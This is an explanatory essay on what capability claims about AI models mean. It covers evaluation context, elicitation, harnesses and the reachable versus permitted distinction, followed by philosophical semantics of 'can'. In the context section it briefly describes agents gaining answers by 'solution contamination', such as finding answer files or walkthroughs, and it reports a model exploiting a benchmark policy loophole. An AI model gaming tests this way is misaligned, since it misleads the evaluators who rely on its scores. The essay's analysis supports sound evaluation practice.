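# What a Model Can Do: Capability, Elicitation and the Context a Model Can Access

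## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

A capability claim states that an artificial intelligence model can perform some task, such as passing a bar examination or finding a flaw in a program. Developers publish such claims when they release a model, and governments consult them when deciding how closely to regulate one. The evidence comes mostly from evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. A model always works from a prompt, sometimes with documents and software tools, and within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. Changing any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same. The word "can" has a similar dependence on context, which linguists and philosophers were studying well before language models existed.

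Suppose an analyst asks a language model by what percentage a small furniture company's operating profit rose from 2023 to 2024. In the first test, the model receives only the question and gives a plausible but wrong figure. In the second, the analyst pastes all forty pages of the company's accounts before the question, and the model finds both profits and calculates the percentage correctly. In the third, the accounts are in a spreadsheet that the model can query. The model requests two cells, has the spreadsheet do the division and gets the same correct answer. It processes only a small fraction of the text, so this test costs much less than the second. Which of these results shows whether the model can answer the question?

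Someone who wants to know which facts the model retains from training will choose the first score. A firm that would always give the model the accounts has more use for the other two. We cannot tell from the scores alone which one shows what the model can do. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that researchers often present a test score as a direct measurement of capability when it is an inference, and that this inference presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at a task.

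### How text enters and leaves a model

A model is a trained network, identified by its architecture (the plan of its calculations) and its weights (the numbers set by training). The software around the network does not count as part of the model, although where to draw that line is debatable.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the incoming text into tokens, and the network uses these to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The software appends that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so two runs on the same input can produce different answers.

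The prompt is the text that the model receives at the start of an attempt. The developer or tester often writes part of it (the system prompt, which gives standing instructions), and the user writes another part. The context window is the largest number of tokens that the network can process at once. The prompt, the model's replies and any material added during the attempt must all fit within it. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses "context" to mean the tokens that the model has before it when it produces the next one. The broader term "accessible context" means everything the model can read, call or use during an attempt, including a file it has not opened and a second try it has not used.

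A network that only produces tokens cannot open a spreadsheet itself, but it can write a tool call, a request in an agreed format that might give the name of a function and a range of cells. Other software, called the harness or scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context window. The harness also feeds the model its inputs and manages its memory. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model together with scaffolding software that equips it with tools. An agent, in this usage, runs in a loop and chooses its own next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together. A score for the pair does not show how much each contributed.

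Testers may also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt and can be far larger than the window. When a long session fills the window, the harness has to make room. One way is compaction, which replaces the older part of the session with a shorter version. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs and drops redundant tool results. Work then resumes with the summary and the five files the agent used most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can discard details that turn out to matter later. An agent can also write notes to a file outside the window and read them back, or pass a search to a sub-agent. The sub-agent starts with a clean window, may go through tens of thousands of tokens, and often returns a summary of one or two thousand.

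### The layers of accessible context

The table orders accessible context roughly by distance from the network. It starts with the settings under which the network produces a token and ends with the web, which no tester controls. The right-hand column continues the made-up example.

| Layer | What belongs to it | In the made-up accounts test |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and serving settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, the provider's way of running the model | The analyst turns reasoning effort up |
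| Instructions | System prompt, wording of the question, answer format | A request to show the calculation first |
| Worked examples | Solved cases in the prompt | Profit growth at two other companies |
| Documents | Texts in the prompt | The forty pages of accounts |
| Closed tools | Calculators, code and files inside the test environment | The spreadsheet |
| Memory | Notes, compacted history, reports from sub-agents | A note of the 2023 profit from earlier in the session |
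| Budget | Tokens, time and attempts, which limit the use of every other layer | 50,000 tokens and three tries |
| Live web access | Search engines and pages that change from day to day | The company's own website |

Even the settings in the first row can change a result. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Setting it to zero does not make the output fully repeatable, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The way a provider's computers batch requests, for example, can still cause variation. Reasoning effort is the amount of intermediate working that a model produces before it answers, and increasing it generally raises performance and cost. Two providers can also serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities,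 according to the guide, since one may accept longer text or store the weights at lower precision, a practice called quantisation.

Adding more context does not always help. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" to describe how a model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens in its window grows, though accuracy falls less sharply in some models than in others. It attributes this partly to the models' architecture. Every token can bear on every other, so *n* tokens produce *n*² pairwise relationships, and doubling the text quadruples them. Training data also tends to contain more short sequences than long ones. Oversized tool sets cause problems too, because they make it unclear which tool to use. In the accounts test, the model might therefore do better with the two relevant pages than with all forty.

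### Capability, performance and propensity

A model's performance on one occasion is poor evidence that it has or lacks a capability, because a capability is supposed to hold across occasions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a capable model may fail an item because of chance in sampling, ambiguous wording, or a grading program that cannot parse the answer. It therefore defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of test items with similar conditions. Repeated failure can also mislead. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of a hundred attempts at a task, the most common cause is a broken task.

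A single success may be a lucky guess, so *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability through *P*(*q*), the probability that the model solves task *q* within a fixed computing budget. If *P*(*q*) is below a vanishingly small bound ε, success is practically impossible. If it reaches a higher threshold δ, the model can solve the task reliably. Between the two, results vary widely from run to run. The definition allows any δ above 0 and up to 1, so someone has to choose a value that suits the use. A sensible threshold for a homework helper would be too low for a system that doses medicine.

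Propensity is how often a model does something unprompted or in ordinary use. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever someone tells it to consult the spreadsheet, but guesses from memory in nine out of ten everyday conversations. It has the capability but a low propensity to use it. Refusals make the two harder to tell apart, because a model that declines a dangerous request scores zero on it whether or not it could have fulfilled it. Evaluators should therefore record whether a model's safeguards were on or off, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends. Researchers separately study what a person can do with the model's help, by comparing people who have the model with people who have, say, only an internet search.

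### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Because scores depend on context, evaluators search for prompts, tools, harnesses or light additional training under which the model performs as well as it can. This search is elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split up the task
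- access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
- several candidate answers, with a choice of the best
- an agent scaffold that guides the model through successive revisions
- several instances of the model that criticise one another's work.

The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute. Testers who skip elicitation risk underestimating what a skilled or malicious user could get out of the same model.

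The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would have produced. For example, a model might answer 40 of 100 questions with a plain prompt, but 70 after a month of work on the prompt and harness. The gap is then 30 points, but an evaluator who stopped at the plain prompt would not know that. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's own evaluation as a lower bound, which an outsider with a better harness or more compute can exceed. Elicitation can also make a score too high. If evaluators tune a prompt on the test questions, it may overfit, and the score would then drop on new questions.

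The size of the gap depends on which changes count as elicitation. If evaluators may add the accounts to the prompt, the wrong answer from memory in the opening example shows a wide gap. If they want to measure what the model can answer from memory, adding the accounts makes it a different task, and only changes such as a clearer question would count. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows for both aims, because it says elicitation need not seek the upper limit of a model's capabilities, only the level relevant to what the evaluator set out to measure.

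### Supplied, permitted and reachable context

Supplied context is the material the tester puts in front of the model, such as the forty pages in the second accounts test. Permitted context is everything the model may use under the rules of the test. In the third test, this is the whole spreadsheet, although the model requests only two cells. Reachable context is everything the model can get at, with or without permission. If the computer that holds the spreadsheet also holds a forgotten file with the correct answers, that file is reachable but not permitted.

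The difference between permitted and reachable context becomes important with agents. NIST observes that the ability to run code is flexible enough to open many unintended ways of solving a test task. It calls it "solution contamination" when a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, such as a published walkthrough it finds online. Testers can reduce the risk by isolating the test environment and cutting off internet access where the task does not need it. A model that finds the answer file has shown some skill at searching computers, but its score is not evidence that it can analyse accounts.

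A model may also be unable to reach information that it is permitted to use. For example, a tester may allow web searches without noticing that the relevant site blocks automated visitors, and the model then fails because it can't get the information. Strictly speaking, accessible context is what the model can reach, but people who make capability claims usually mean what it is permitted to use. A sound test has to make the two match or report where they differed.

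### The form of a capability claim

A complete capability claim has four parts: *model M can do X, given context C, with reliability r*. Stated this way, the three results of the accounts test don't contradict each other, because they concern the same model and task in three different contexts.

A claim that a model can do a task needs to define success as well as name the task. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy in a benchmark problem about booking a flight and came up with a better solution for the user. This counted as a failure under the written criteria.

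Published research often leaves C out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited academic papers that evaluate language models, dated from 2022 to early 2026. Only 21.2 percent of the full-text articles on reasoning models, and 2.2 percent of abstracts, disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Papers often omit M too, and they estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of about particular models. They argue that a capability claim made without the elicitation set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration. Their audit covers what authors reported, so it cannot show how many of the findings would change under other settings. Consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge" in January 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide.

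Measuring reliability requires a rule for counting attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which evaluators call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all *k* succeed, pass^k, is *p*^*k*. In an example that Anthropic uses, an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time makes three attempts. The chance that all three succeed is about 42 percent, and the chance that at least one does is about 98 percent. The higher figure helps a user only if something, such as a test program, can pick out the correct attempt. The same model on the same task can have an r of 42, 75 or 98 percent, depending on the rule.

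## How does a set of premises fix the meaning of "can"?

The capability claims set out above state what a model can do "given context C". Ordinary sentences with "can" also depend on context, although speakers seldom say what they take as given. On the standard account in philosophy and linguistics, such a sentence is true or false only relative to a premise set, the set of facts that the speaker holds fixed.

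Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, says that something can happen if its happening is compossible with certain facts, meaning that it and they could all be true together. Context determines which facts count, though sometimes not well enough. An ape can't speak Finnish because the anatomy and operation of its larynx and nervous system rule that out. Lewis can, relative to the corresponding facts about himself, but he can't once his lack of training in Finnish also counts. Switching to another word doesn't help, in his view, because "ability", "capacity" and "power" don't seem to correspond to different fixed lists of relevant facts.

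Lewis needed the rule to solve a puzzle about time travel. Tim travels back to 1920, and in 1921 he lies in wait to shoot his grandfather, who in fact died in bed in 1957. Tim has an excellent rifle, long practice and a clear shot at twenty yards, so he can kill his grandfather. But Grandfather survived 1921, and changing the past is logically impossible, so Tim can't kill him. Lewis accepts both conclusions. The killing is compossible with the facts about the rifle, the skill and the line of fire, but not with a larger set that includes Grandfather's survival. A speaker may reasonably choose either set. The mistake is to switch between them, say that Tim both can and can't kill Grandfather, and treat the contradiction as proof that time travel is impossible.

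Even so, some choices of facts are more sensible than others. Lewis adds a second sniper, Tom, who has the same rifle and skill but is not a time traveller, and who also fails to kill his target. Nobody says Tom couldn't have done it just because his target lived until 1934. When we judge what people can do, we ordinarily leave out what happens later. Fatalists, as Lewis describes them, bring such facts back in. They argue that Lewis can't vote Republican because it was already true in 1548 that he would not do so 428 years later. Lewis replies that this is a fact about the future phrased as a fact about the past.

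The same trick would work on a language model. If a tester ran a model with a fixed random seed and it answered a question wrongly, no other answer would have been possible given the weights, the prompt, the seed and the exact hardware arithmetic. If the premises include all of these facts, the model can do only what it does, and a capability claim adds nothing to the record of the run. People who say that the model can answer the question leave out the seed, much as they leave out whatever spoiled Tom's shot. Calling the question "beyond the model" would put the result back into the premises without anyone noticing.

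Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes "compossible" in Lewis's rule to mean logically compatible, and objects that the Finnish example then fails the rule's own test. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it, since there is no contradiction in a person waking up one day speaking the language. The natural reply is to add the premise that nobody speaks a language without learning it. That saves the example, but premise sets then need general regularities as well as particular facts. Likewise, the premise "The accounts are not in the prompt" does not by itself exclude a correct answer from a model. We also need to assume that the model did not memorise the figures in training. Even then a lucky guess remains possible, which is a separate difficulty for the rule.

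### The compatibility rule

Lewis gave the idea in a few paragraphs while discussing something else, and the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed it into a theory of what modal words mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities*, no rigorous semantics for "can" and "is able to" existed before her work. In *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, Kratzer (1977) argues that modality in natural language is relative, and gives preliminary definitions of "must" in terms of logical consequence and of "can" in terms of compatibility.

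On Kratzer's view, "must" has one meaning, and the premises vary with the use. This is simpler than giving the word a separate meaning for each use. In a teaching handout on this work, Menéndez-Benito (2007) lists the sentences "John must have been the murderer", "John must go to jail" and "John must sneeze". The premises concern evidence in the first, law in the second and the state of John's nose in the third. A speaker can make them explicit with a phrase such as "in view of the evidence" or "in view of the law".

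The formal version uses a conversational background, which is a function *f* that assigns a premise set *f*(*w*) to each circumstance *w*. A circumstance is a complete way things might be, which philosophers usually call a possible world. For any statement *p*:

- "must *p*" is true at *w* when *p* follows from *f*(*w*)
- "can *p*" is true at *w* when *p* is compatible with everything in *f*(*w*) taken together.

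The two definitions are consistent, because *p* can be the case exactly when it is false that not-*p* must be the case. Mandelkern's *Modals and conditionals* describes the standard analysis in terms of "accessible" worlds. If we count a world as accessible from *w* when every premise in *f*(*w*) is true there, both descriptions make "can *p*" true at *w* if *p* holds in at least one accessible world.

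Adding a premise can therefore make a true "can" claim false, but it can never make a false one true, because if *p* is compatible with ten premises, it is also compatible with any five of them. A model that receives forty pages of accounts can do more than before because the premise "the model has the question and the accounts" replaces "the model has only the question". If the premise set includes neither, both possibilities remain open, and "the model can work out the profit growth" is true as long as the model might receive the accounts and succeed. A capability claim that omits its context is therefore easier to satisfy than one that includes it.

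The paraphrase with "in view of" has limits. Mandelkern compares "might" with "for all we know", which should mean about the same on the standard analysis. "Suppose that, for all we know, it is raining, but it isn't" makes sense, while "Suppose that it might be raining, but it isn't" sounds incoherent. This is evidence about "might" when it concerns what we know, and it doesn't directly challenge the rule for what someone is able to do. Whether Kratzer's semantics is right for that use of "can" is still an open question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which lists several published challenges.

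### Fixed and varying premises

A phrase like "in view of what the documents say" stands for a function from circumstances to sets of premises, because what the documents say can differ from one circumstance to another. Suppose a staff handbook allows eight weeks of unpaid leave, but would have allowed twelve if the board had passed an amendment. "In view of what the handbook says, an employee can take ten weeks" is false, but the same sentence, with the same meaning, would have been true if the amendment had passed. Its meaning stays the same because the function does, even though the function gives a different set of premises in each circumstance.

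A function *f* may also return the same set for every circumstance *w*, so a claim about documents has two readings. On the fixed reading, *f*(*w*) always contains the documents that someone actually supplied. On the varying reading, *f*(*w*) contains the documents provided in *w*.

Consider a made-up support assistant. A search program looks through an index of company documents, and the model answers only from what the search retrieves. A customer asks how long the warranty on a pump lasts. In circumstance *w*₁ the index holds the warranty booklet. In *w*₂ nobody has uploaded it, and no other document gives the warranty period. Let *p* be "the model gives the correct period". We need two premises:

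- *R*: the model gives an answer only if a document in the index states it.
- *H*: the index holds a document that states the correct period.

On the varying reading, *f*(*w*₁) is {*R*, *H*}. These premises are consistent with *p*, so the model can answer. But *f*(*w*₂) is {*R*, not-*H*}, and these premises together exclude a correct answer, so the model can't. On the fixed reading, we choose one index and use it for both circumstances. If we choose the index that holds the booklet, the premises are {*R*, *H*} in both circumstances, and the sentence "the model can answer" is true in both. If we choose the other index, the sentence is false in both.

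| Circumstance | Varying reading | Fixed reading, index with the booklet | Fixed reading, index without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁: the booklet is in the index | can | can | can't |
| *w*₂: the booklet is missing | can't | can | can't |

On the fixed reading, the model can answer even in *w*₂, where it is going to tell the customer that it found nothing. The sentence is about how the model does with a certain set of documents, and the empty index in *w*₂ doesn't change that. Someone comparing two models would want this reading, because both should work from the same material. The manager of the support desk needs the varying reading to find out whether customers are getting answers today.

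The two readings always agree about the circumstance that supplied the fixed documents. If a tester runs the assistant in *w*₂ and fixes the index found there, the assistant can't answer on either reading. A single test result therefore doesn't show which reading the tester had in mind. The readings differ when someone applies the result to another index, or says something like "if we had uploaded the booklet, the model could have answered". To assess that sentence from *w*₂, we have to evaluate "can" at *w*₁. The sentence is true on the varying reading, but false if we keep the index fixed as it is in *w*₂, without the booklet.

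On a live web, the circumstance changes even if nobody changes the test. Suppose a tester gives a model a search engine and asks which firm won the contract to rebuild a certain bridge (again a made-up case). In March no page names the winner, and the model fails. The city announces the result in June, and in September the same model, with the same settings, finds the announcement and answers correctly. On the varying reading, "the model can answer this from the web" was false in March and is true in September, because the web has changed. If we hold the March web fixed, the claim is still false in September, but the tester could check that only by running the model on a saved copy of the March pages.

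Suppose the tester had tried one model in March and its successor in September. The rise in the score would look like evidence that the successor was better, but the tester could not tell how much of the rise came from the announcement. Running the older model again in September would help, because both models would then be searching roughly the same web. It would not settle whether finding a published answer should count as solving the problem.

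### When the premises conflict

The compatibility rule fails if the premises contradict each other. Every "can" is then false, because nothing is compatible with a contradictory set. Every "must" is also true, because everything follows from such a set (*ex falso quodlibet*). In the second half of the 1977 article, Kratzer tries, step by step, to avoid most of these consequences.

Legal premises can contradict each other because courts disagree. *Must and Can* (2008), a philosopher's blog post about Kratzer's proposal, uses a set of legal judgments {*p*, not-*p*, *q*}. As an invented example, suppose one court rules that tenants are liable for storm damage (*p*), another rules that they aren't (not-*p*), and nobody disputes a third judgment, that landlords must return deposits (*q*). Under the original rule, the disagreement about storm damage would wrongly make it true that, in view of the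 law, everyone must commit murder.

Kratzer's repair looks at the consistent subsets of the premises. Here there are six: the empty set, {*p*}, {not-*p*}, {*q*}, {*p*, *q*} and {not-*p*, *q*}. "Must *r*" is now true when every one of these can be extended to one from which *r* follows, where a set also counts as an extension of itself. We can work through the cases:

1. For *q*, each subset either contains *q* already or can take it on without contradiction. Landlords must return deposits.
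2. For *p*, the subset {not-*p*} gets in the way. Its only extensions are itself and {not-*p*, *q*}, and *p* follows from neither. It is false that tenants must be liable, and by the same reasoning false that they must not be.
3. For an unrelated statement such as "everyone commits murder", no consistent subset implies it, so it is false that everyone must.

When the list of premises is finite, this can be put more simply in terms of its largest consistent subsets, here {*p*, *q*} and {not-*p*, *q*}. Something must be the case if it follows from every one of these subsets, and can be the case if it is compatible with at least one. So, in view of the judgments, tenants can be liable and can be free of liability, but landlords can't keep deposits.

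Language models easily end up with conflicting instructions. For example, a system prompt might tell a model to reply only in French and never to name other customers, while the user asks for a reply only in English. The largest consistent sets of these instructions are "French, no names" and "English, no names". In view of the instructions, the model can reply in French or in English, but it can't name another customer. This "can" concerns what the instructions allow, though the model may well be able to print a customer's name in spite of them.

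The result also depends on how we divide the text into premises. If the whole system prompt counts as a single premise, "French and no names", then the user's request contradicts all of it. The largest consistent sets are now the system prompt alone and the user's request alone. The request does not mention names, so it no longer follows that the model must leave them out. The logic does not determine what counts as one instruction, so an evaluator who applies the rule to a prompt has to decide.

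*Must and Can* objects that, under the repair, a premise loses its "must" whenever another premise contradicts it, even if the contradiction comes from a source that deserves little weight. The post's example is the former White House official Scooter Libby, whose prison sentence President Bush commuted on the ground that prison was too harsh for a first offender of his kind. Federal sentencing guidelines prescribe prison for such offenders. Once the commutation counts as one more legal judgment, the repaired rule no longer implies that the next offender must go to prison. The post regards that result as plainly wrong. In the example of the two languages, a developer who wants the system prompt to prevail would have a similar complaint, because the repair gives the two instructions equal weight.

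The post's other objection concerns statements that are necessarily true or necessarily false. Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, has no accepted proof, so in view of what we know, it may be false. But if it is true, it is true in every possible world, and the rule then implies that it cannot be false, whatever we know. The post proposes including impossible worlds, but only those relevantly similar to ours. "Can" would then no longer be limited to what is logically possible, but the rule would need an account of what makes an impossible world similar to the actual one.

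### Facts on one side, standards on the other

Kratzer later divided the premises between two conversational backgrounds. The modal base supplies facts, which determine the possible worlds under consideration. The ordering source supplies a standard, such as the law or someone's wishes, which ranks those worlds. Zvolenszky's *The Lost Pillar of Deontic Modality* (2007) states the resulting definition, on which "it can be that *p*" is true if *p* holds in at least one of the worlds in the modal base that the ordering source ranks highest. "Must" requires *p* to hold in all of them. Kratzer asks readers to use her updated account, *The Notional Category of Modality* (2012), in place of her 1981 and 1991 versions.

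A parking offence shows why the division helps. In *Modality and Language*, Robin has double-parked, and the traffic by-laws require a fine. Suppose we put everything into one set of premises: Robin double-parked, nobody double-parks, and anyone who double-parks pays a fine. The first two contradict each other, so we apply the consistent-subset repair, which gives two largest subsets. The one containing the offence implies that Robin pays a fine, but the one containing the ban does not. It would then be false that Robin must pay, even though the by-laws require it.

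With two backgrounds, the offence belongs to the modal base, so we consider only circumstances in which Robin double-parked. The by-laws only rank these circumstances. All of them break the ban on double-parking, but those in which Robin pays at least comply with the rule about fines, so they rank highest, and Robin must pay. *Modality and Language* points out that the sentence could still be false, either because Robin didn't double-park or because the by-laws don't require a fine.

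The same two questions apply to documents. A document's availability to a model is a fact about the circumstance, and it belongs in the modal base. The document's content can serve as a standard, as the by-laws do. Suppose a hypothetical travel assistant answers only from its index, which holds a policy with a hotel limit of £150 a night, but the company has since raised the limit to £180. Because the policy is available, the assistant can report £150. In view of what the policy says, an employee can't claim £170. The assistant can't give the correct limit, because its document is out of date. If we treated the policy's content as a fact, we would consider only circumstances in which the limit is £150, and the assistant's wrong answer would count as correct.

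Instructions fit this scheme too. A model's tools and files go into the modal base, and the system prompt and the user's request go into the ordering source. Conflicting instructions then cause no logical problem. If one asks for French and the other for English, a reply in either language satisfies one of them. To make the system prompt prevail, a developer would have to give it more weight in the ranking, a decision Kratzer's framework can represent once someone has made it.

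### Are disagreements about "can" only about premises?

If "can" depends on premises, two people who seem to contradict each other may both be right. In the accounts test from the beginning, one person says the model can't work out the company's profit growth, because they are thinking of the model with only the question. Another says it can, because they are thinking of the model with the spreadsheet. Two people could disagree in the same way about whether Lewis could speak Finnish, if one was thinking of his larynx and the other of his education.

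To test this diagnosis, each person can write down their premises, and both can then judge the claim relative to each list. If they agree on every judgment, the original dispute was about which premises to use when interpreting "can". This would probably resolve many arguments about model capability, although none of the works discussed here reports a count.

Some disagreements would remain because they are about facts. Two people may both hold fixed that the model has the spreadsheet and still disagree, because one of them believes the connection was broken during the test. Or they may agree about the connection but disagree about whether the model can query the right cells. An experiment or a log file could settle these disagreements. Relativity to premises doesn't settle them, just as it doesn't settle whether Robin double-parked.

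The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what an ability is from the question of what sentences about abilities mean, and Kratzer's theory addresses the second. Someone might accept the theory and still hold that training gives a model lasting properties that don't depend on the premises we have in mind when we talk. Two people could then agree about every relativised "can" sentence but disagree about what explains the model's successes.

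They may also disagree about which premises ought to count. Suppose that an official has to decide whether a model is safe to release, and that the model can plan a cyberattack with an expensive harness but not with an ordinary chat window. The developer and the official accept both statements. The developer wants to publish the result for the chat window, because most customers will use that. The official wants to publish the result for the harness, because an attacker could build one. Lewis would tell them to choose a set of premises and keep to it. His treatment of fatalism rules out some choices, such as counting the outcome of the test among the premises, but it rules out neither of theirs. The meaning of "can" doesn't determine which set to use, so the official has to consider who will use the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

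## Is possible success enough for an ability?

On the compatibility rule, "can" is true of anything the premises leave open. That works for "hydrangeas can grow here", but an ability seems to need more. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) discusses Maisy, who is facing a locked safe and doesn't know the combination, 448-961-5237. Her fingers work and the dial turns, so nothing rules out her dialling those ten digits, and if she did, the safe would open. So under the rule, Maisy can open the safe, though most people would say she can't.

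Changing the premises doesn't solve the problem. "Maisy can dial 448-961-5237" is true, so the possible worlds under consideration must include some in which she dials it, and in each of these she also opens the safe. To make "Maisy can open the safe" false, we would have to exclude all of these worlds, which would make the sentence about dialling false too. Adding her ignorance to the premises doesn't exclude them, because someone who doesn't know a combination may still dial it. Ranking lucky successes below other outcomes would also rank her dialling lower, because whenever Maisy deliberately dials the ten digits without knowing what they do, she opens the safe by luck.

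### An open action that Maisy can't pick out

According to Schwarz, Maisy has the skill and the opportunity to open the safe but lacks information. One of the actions available to her would open it, but she can't tell which. If any ten digits are allowed, there are ten billion sequences to choose from.

Schwarz concludes that "can" has a weaker and a stronger reading. A person can do something *effectively* if she can do something that in fact amounts to it. She can do it *transparently* if, roughly, she can do it simply by deciding to. Maisy can open the safe effectively but not transparently. We tend to overlook the weaker reading in her case because almost anyone can turn a dial. The weaker reading is easier to notice in another of Schwarz's examples, in which Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. Charley can play Eddie's favourite piece,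 and that is to his credit, but if Eddie asks for his favourite, Charley won't know what to play.

The stronger reading matters when we give advice or assign blame. Suppose opening the safe would prevent a tragedy. We could sensibly tell Maisy to dial 448-961-5237, but telling her to open the safe would be useless, and we wouldn't blame her for failing to open it. Schwarz argues that if "ought" implies "can", this "can" must require her to know how to open the safe.

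A language model may have the right action available but be unable to select it. In a hypothetical test, a model must give the four-digit code of a lock it has no information about. It can print any of the 10,000 possible codes, but a single try has only a one in 10,000 chance of success. If it can try every code and see whether the lock opens, it will succeed, but only because the lock reveals which code is right.

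### Kenny's two objections

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in the 1970s that ability isn't any kind of possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities, which John Maier and Sophie Kikkert revised in April 2025, sets out his two objections.

One objection to treating ability as a kind of possibility concerns luck. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime. If ability were a kind of possibility, we would expect it to obey the principle *A* → ◇*A*, which says that whatever happens is possible. That single bullseye would then prove that the player had the ability to hit it, which Kenny denies. A defender can reply that ability follows the modal logic K, which lacks this principle, and not the stronger logic T, which includes it. But if "possible" means compatible with certain facts about the actual world, the principle still holds, because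 the actual world is always compatible with those facts. To avoid it, the defender has to appeal to something besides facts, such as a standard for ranking worlds.

Kenny's other objection uses a pack of cards. Imagine that it is shuffled and face down, and that you may draw one card. You can draw a card that is red or black, since any card will do. It seems that you can't draw a red card on request, or a black one. But the possibility view leads to a different result:

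1. You can draw a red or black card, so in some accessible world you draw one.
2. In that world, the card is red or it is black.
3. If it is red, there is an accessible world in which you draw a red card, so you can draw a red card. If it is black, you can draw a black card by the same reasoning.

You would therefore have at least one of the two abilities that Kenny says you lack. Moving to a weaker logic doesn't help, because even K includes this principle.

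Mark Brown responds by replacing single worlds with sets of worlds. Roughly, each option open to you corresponds to a set of worlds, and you can do something if you do it in every world of one of those sets. If you reach for the top card, you draw a red or black card in every world of the set, but a red one in only some of them. So you can draw a red or black card but can't draw a red one, as Kenny wanted.

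The view that ability requires guaranteed success gives a worse answer about what people can't avoid. "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" means that she is unable to refrain from eating one. On this view, if you are unable to make sure that your card isn't red, you "cannot but draw a red card", even though you may well draw a black one. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) objects to analyses of this kind because they make claims of compulsion too weak.

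### Would she succeed if she tried?

Another approach connects ability with the will. In 1912 G. E. Moore analysed what a person can do as what she would do if she chose to. Later philosophers replaced choosing with trying. On this version of the conditional analysis, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Maisy would almost certainly fail if she tried to open the safe, so the analysis agrees with the ordinary verdict that she can't open it.

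Asking whether someone would succeed if they tried also separates acts that are equally unlikely. Mandelkern and colleagues describe Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard but announces that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. It isn't clearly true that she would hit it if she tried, and her announcement isn't clearly true either. Susie is just as unlikely to say the philosophical sentence "The world is everything that is the case", but she would say it if she tried, and she clearly can.

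The analysis also has several counterexamples. Suppose that, by luck, the first combination Maisy would try is the right one. She would open the safe if she tried, but she still doesn't know how to open it. When a skilled golfer tries an easy shot and misses, we may still say he was able to make it. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and disrupt it.

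The best-known objection comes from Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm. Lehrer imagines a person with a pathological aversion to red candy, perhaps because it looks like drops of blood. Someone offers him a bowl of it. If he tried to take a piece, he would succeed, because he would try only if the aversion were gone. In fact, he can't bring himself to touch the candy. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, report Chisholm's explanation that the analysis leaves open whether the person is able to try.

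### A practically available action

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the connection with trying but change what the person has to try. On their act conditional analysis, someone can do *X* if and only if there is some practically available action *A* such that, if she tried to do *A*, she would do *X*. The action *A* may be *X* itself, but it doesn't have to be. To apply the analysis:

1. List the actions that are practically available to her in the context.
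2. For each action, take the possible world most like ours in which she tries it.
3. Check whether she does *X* in that world.
4. If she does *X* in at least one of these worlds, she can do *X*. If she does *X* in all of them, she cannot but do *X*.

David can breathe normally because working on a paper is on his list, and he would breathe normally while trying to work on it. Even if a gust of wind blew the golfer's ball off course, he was able to make the shot as long as aiming further to the right was on his list and would have worked. Taking a piece of candy isn't on the list for someone with a severe phobia, so it no longer matters what would happen if he tried to take one.

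The results depend on which actions are on the list. As a rough guide, Mandelkern and colleagues include an action if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing *X* or of avoiding *X*, and knows that it is such a way. In their example, Lizzie may press one of a hundred numbered buttons. Button 7 wins a prize, but she doesn't know that. When we ask whether she can win, pressing button 7 is not on the list, because she doesn't know that it is a way of winning. Trying to win is on the list, but it isn't settled that she would win if she tried, so "Lizzie can win the prize" is not determinately true, though they don't call it false. When we ask whether she can press button 7, pressing it is on the list, because she knows that this is a way of pressing it.

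A bystander might still say, "Lizzie can win; she just has to press button 7." Mandelkern and colleagues call this the objective reading, which is based on all the relevant facts, whereas the subjective reading is based only on what she knows.

The objective reading still requires more than possible success. In another example, Smith is an expert darts player who doesn't realise that his darts are heavier than usual. He is able to hit the bullseye in the objective sense, because he only has to allow for the weight. Susie might also hit the bullseye, but she isn't able to in this sense, because she would probably miss even if she knew about the weight.

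In Kenny's card example, the analysis does imply that if you can draw a red or black card on this occasion, you can draw a red one or you can draw a black one. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this, but say that it may not be settled which of the two you can do. That is less comfortable than Kenny's verdict that you can do neither.

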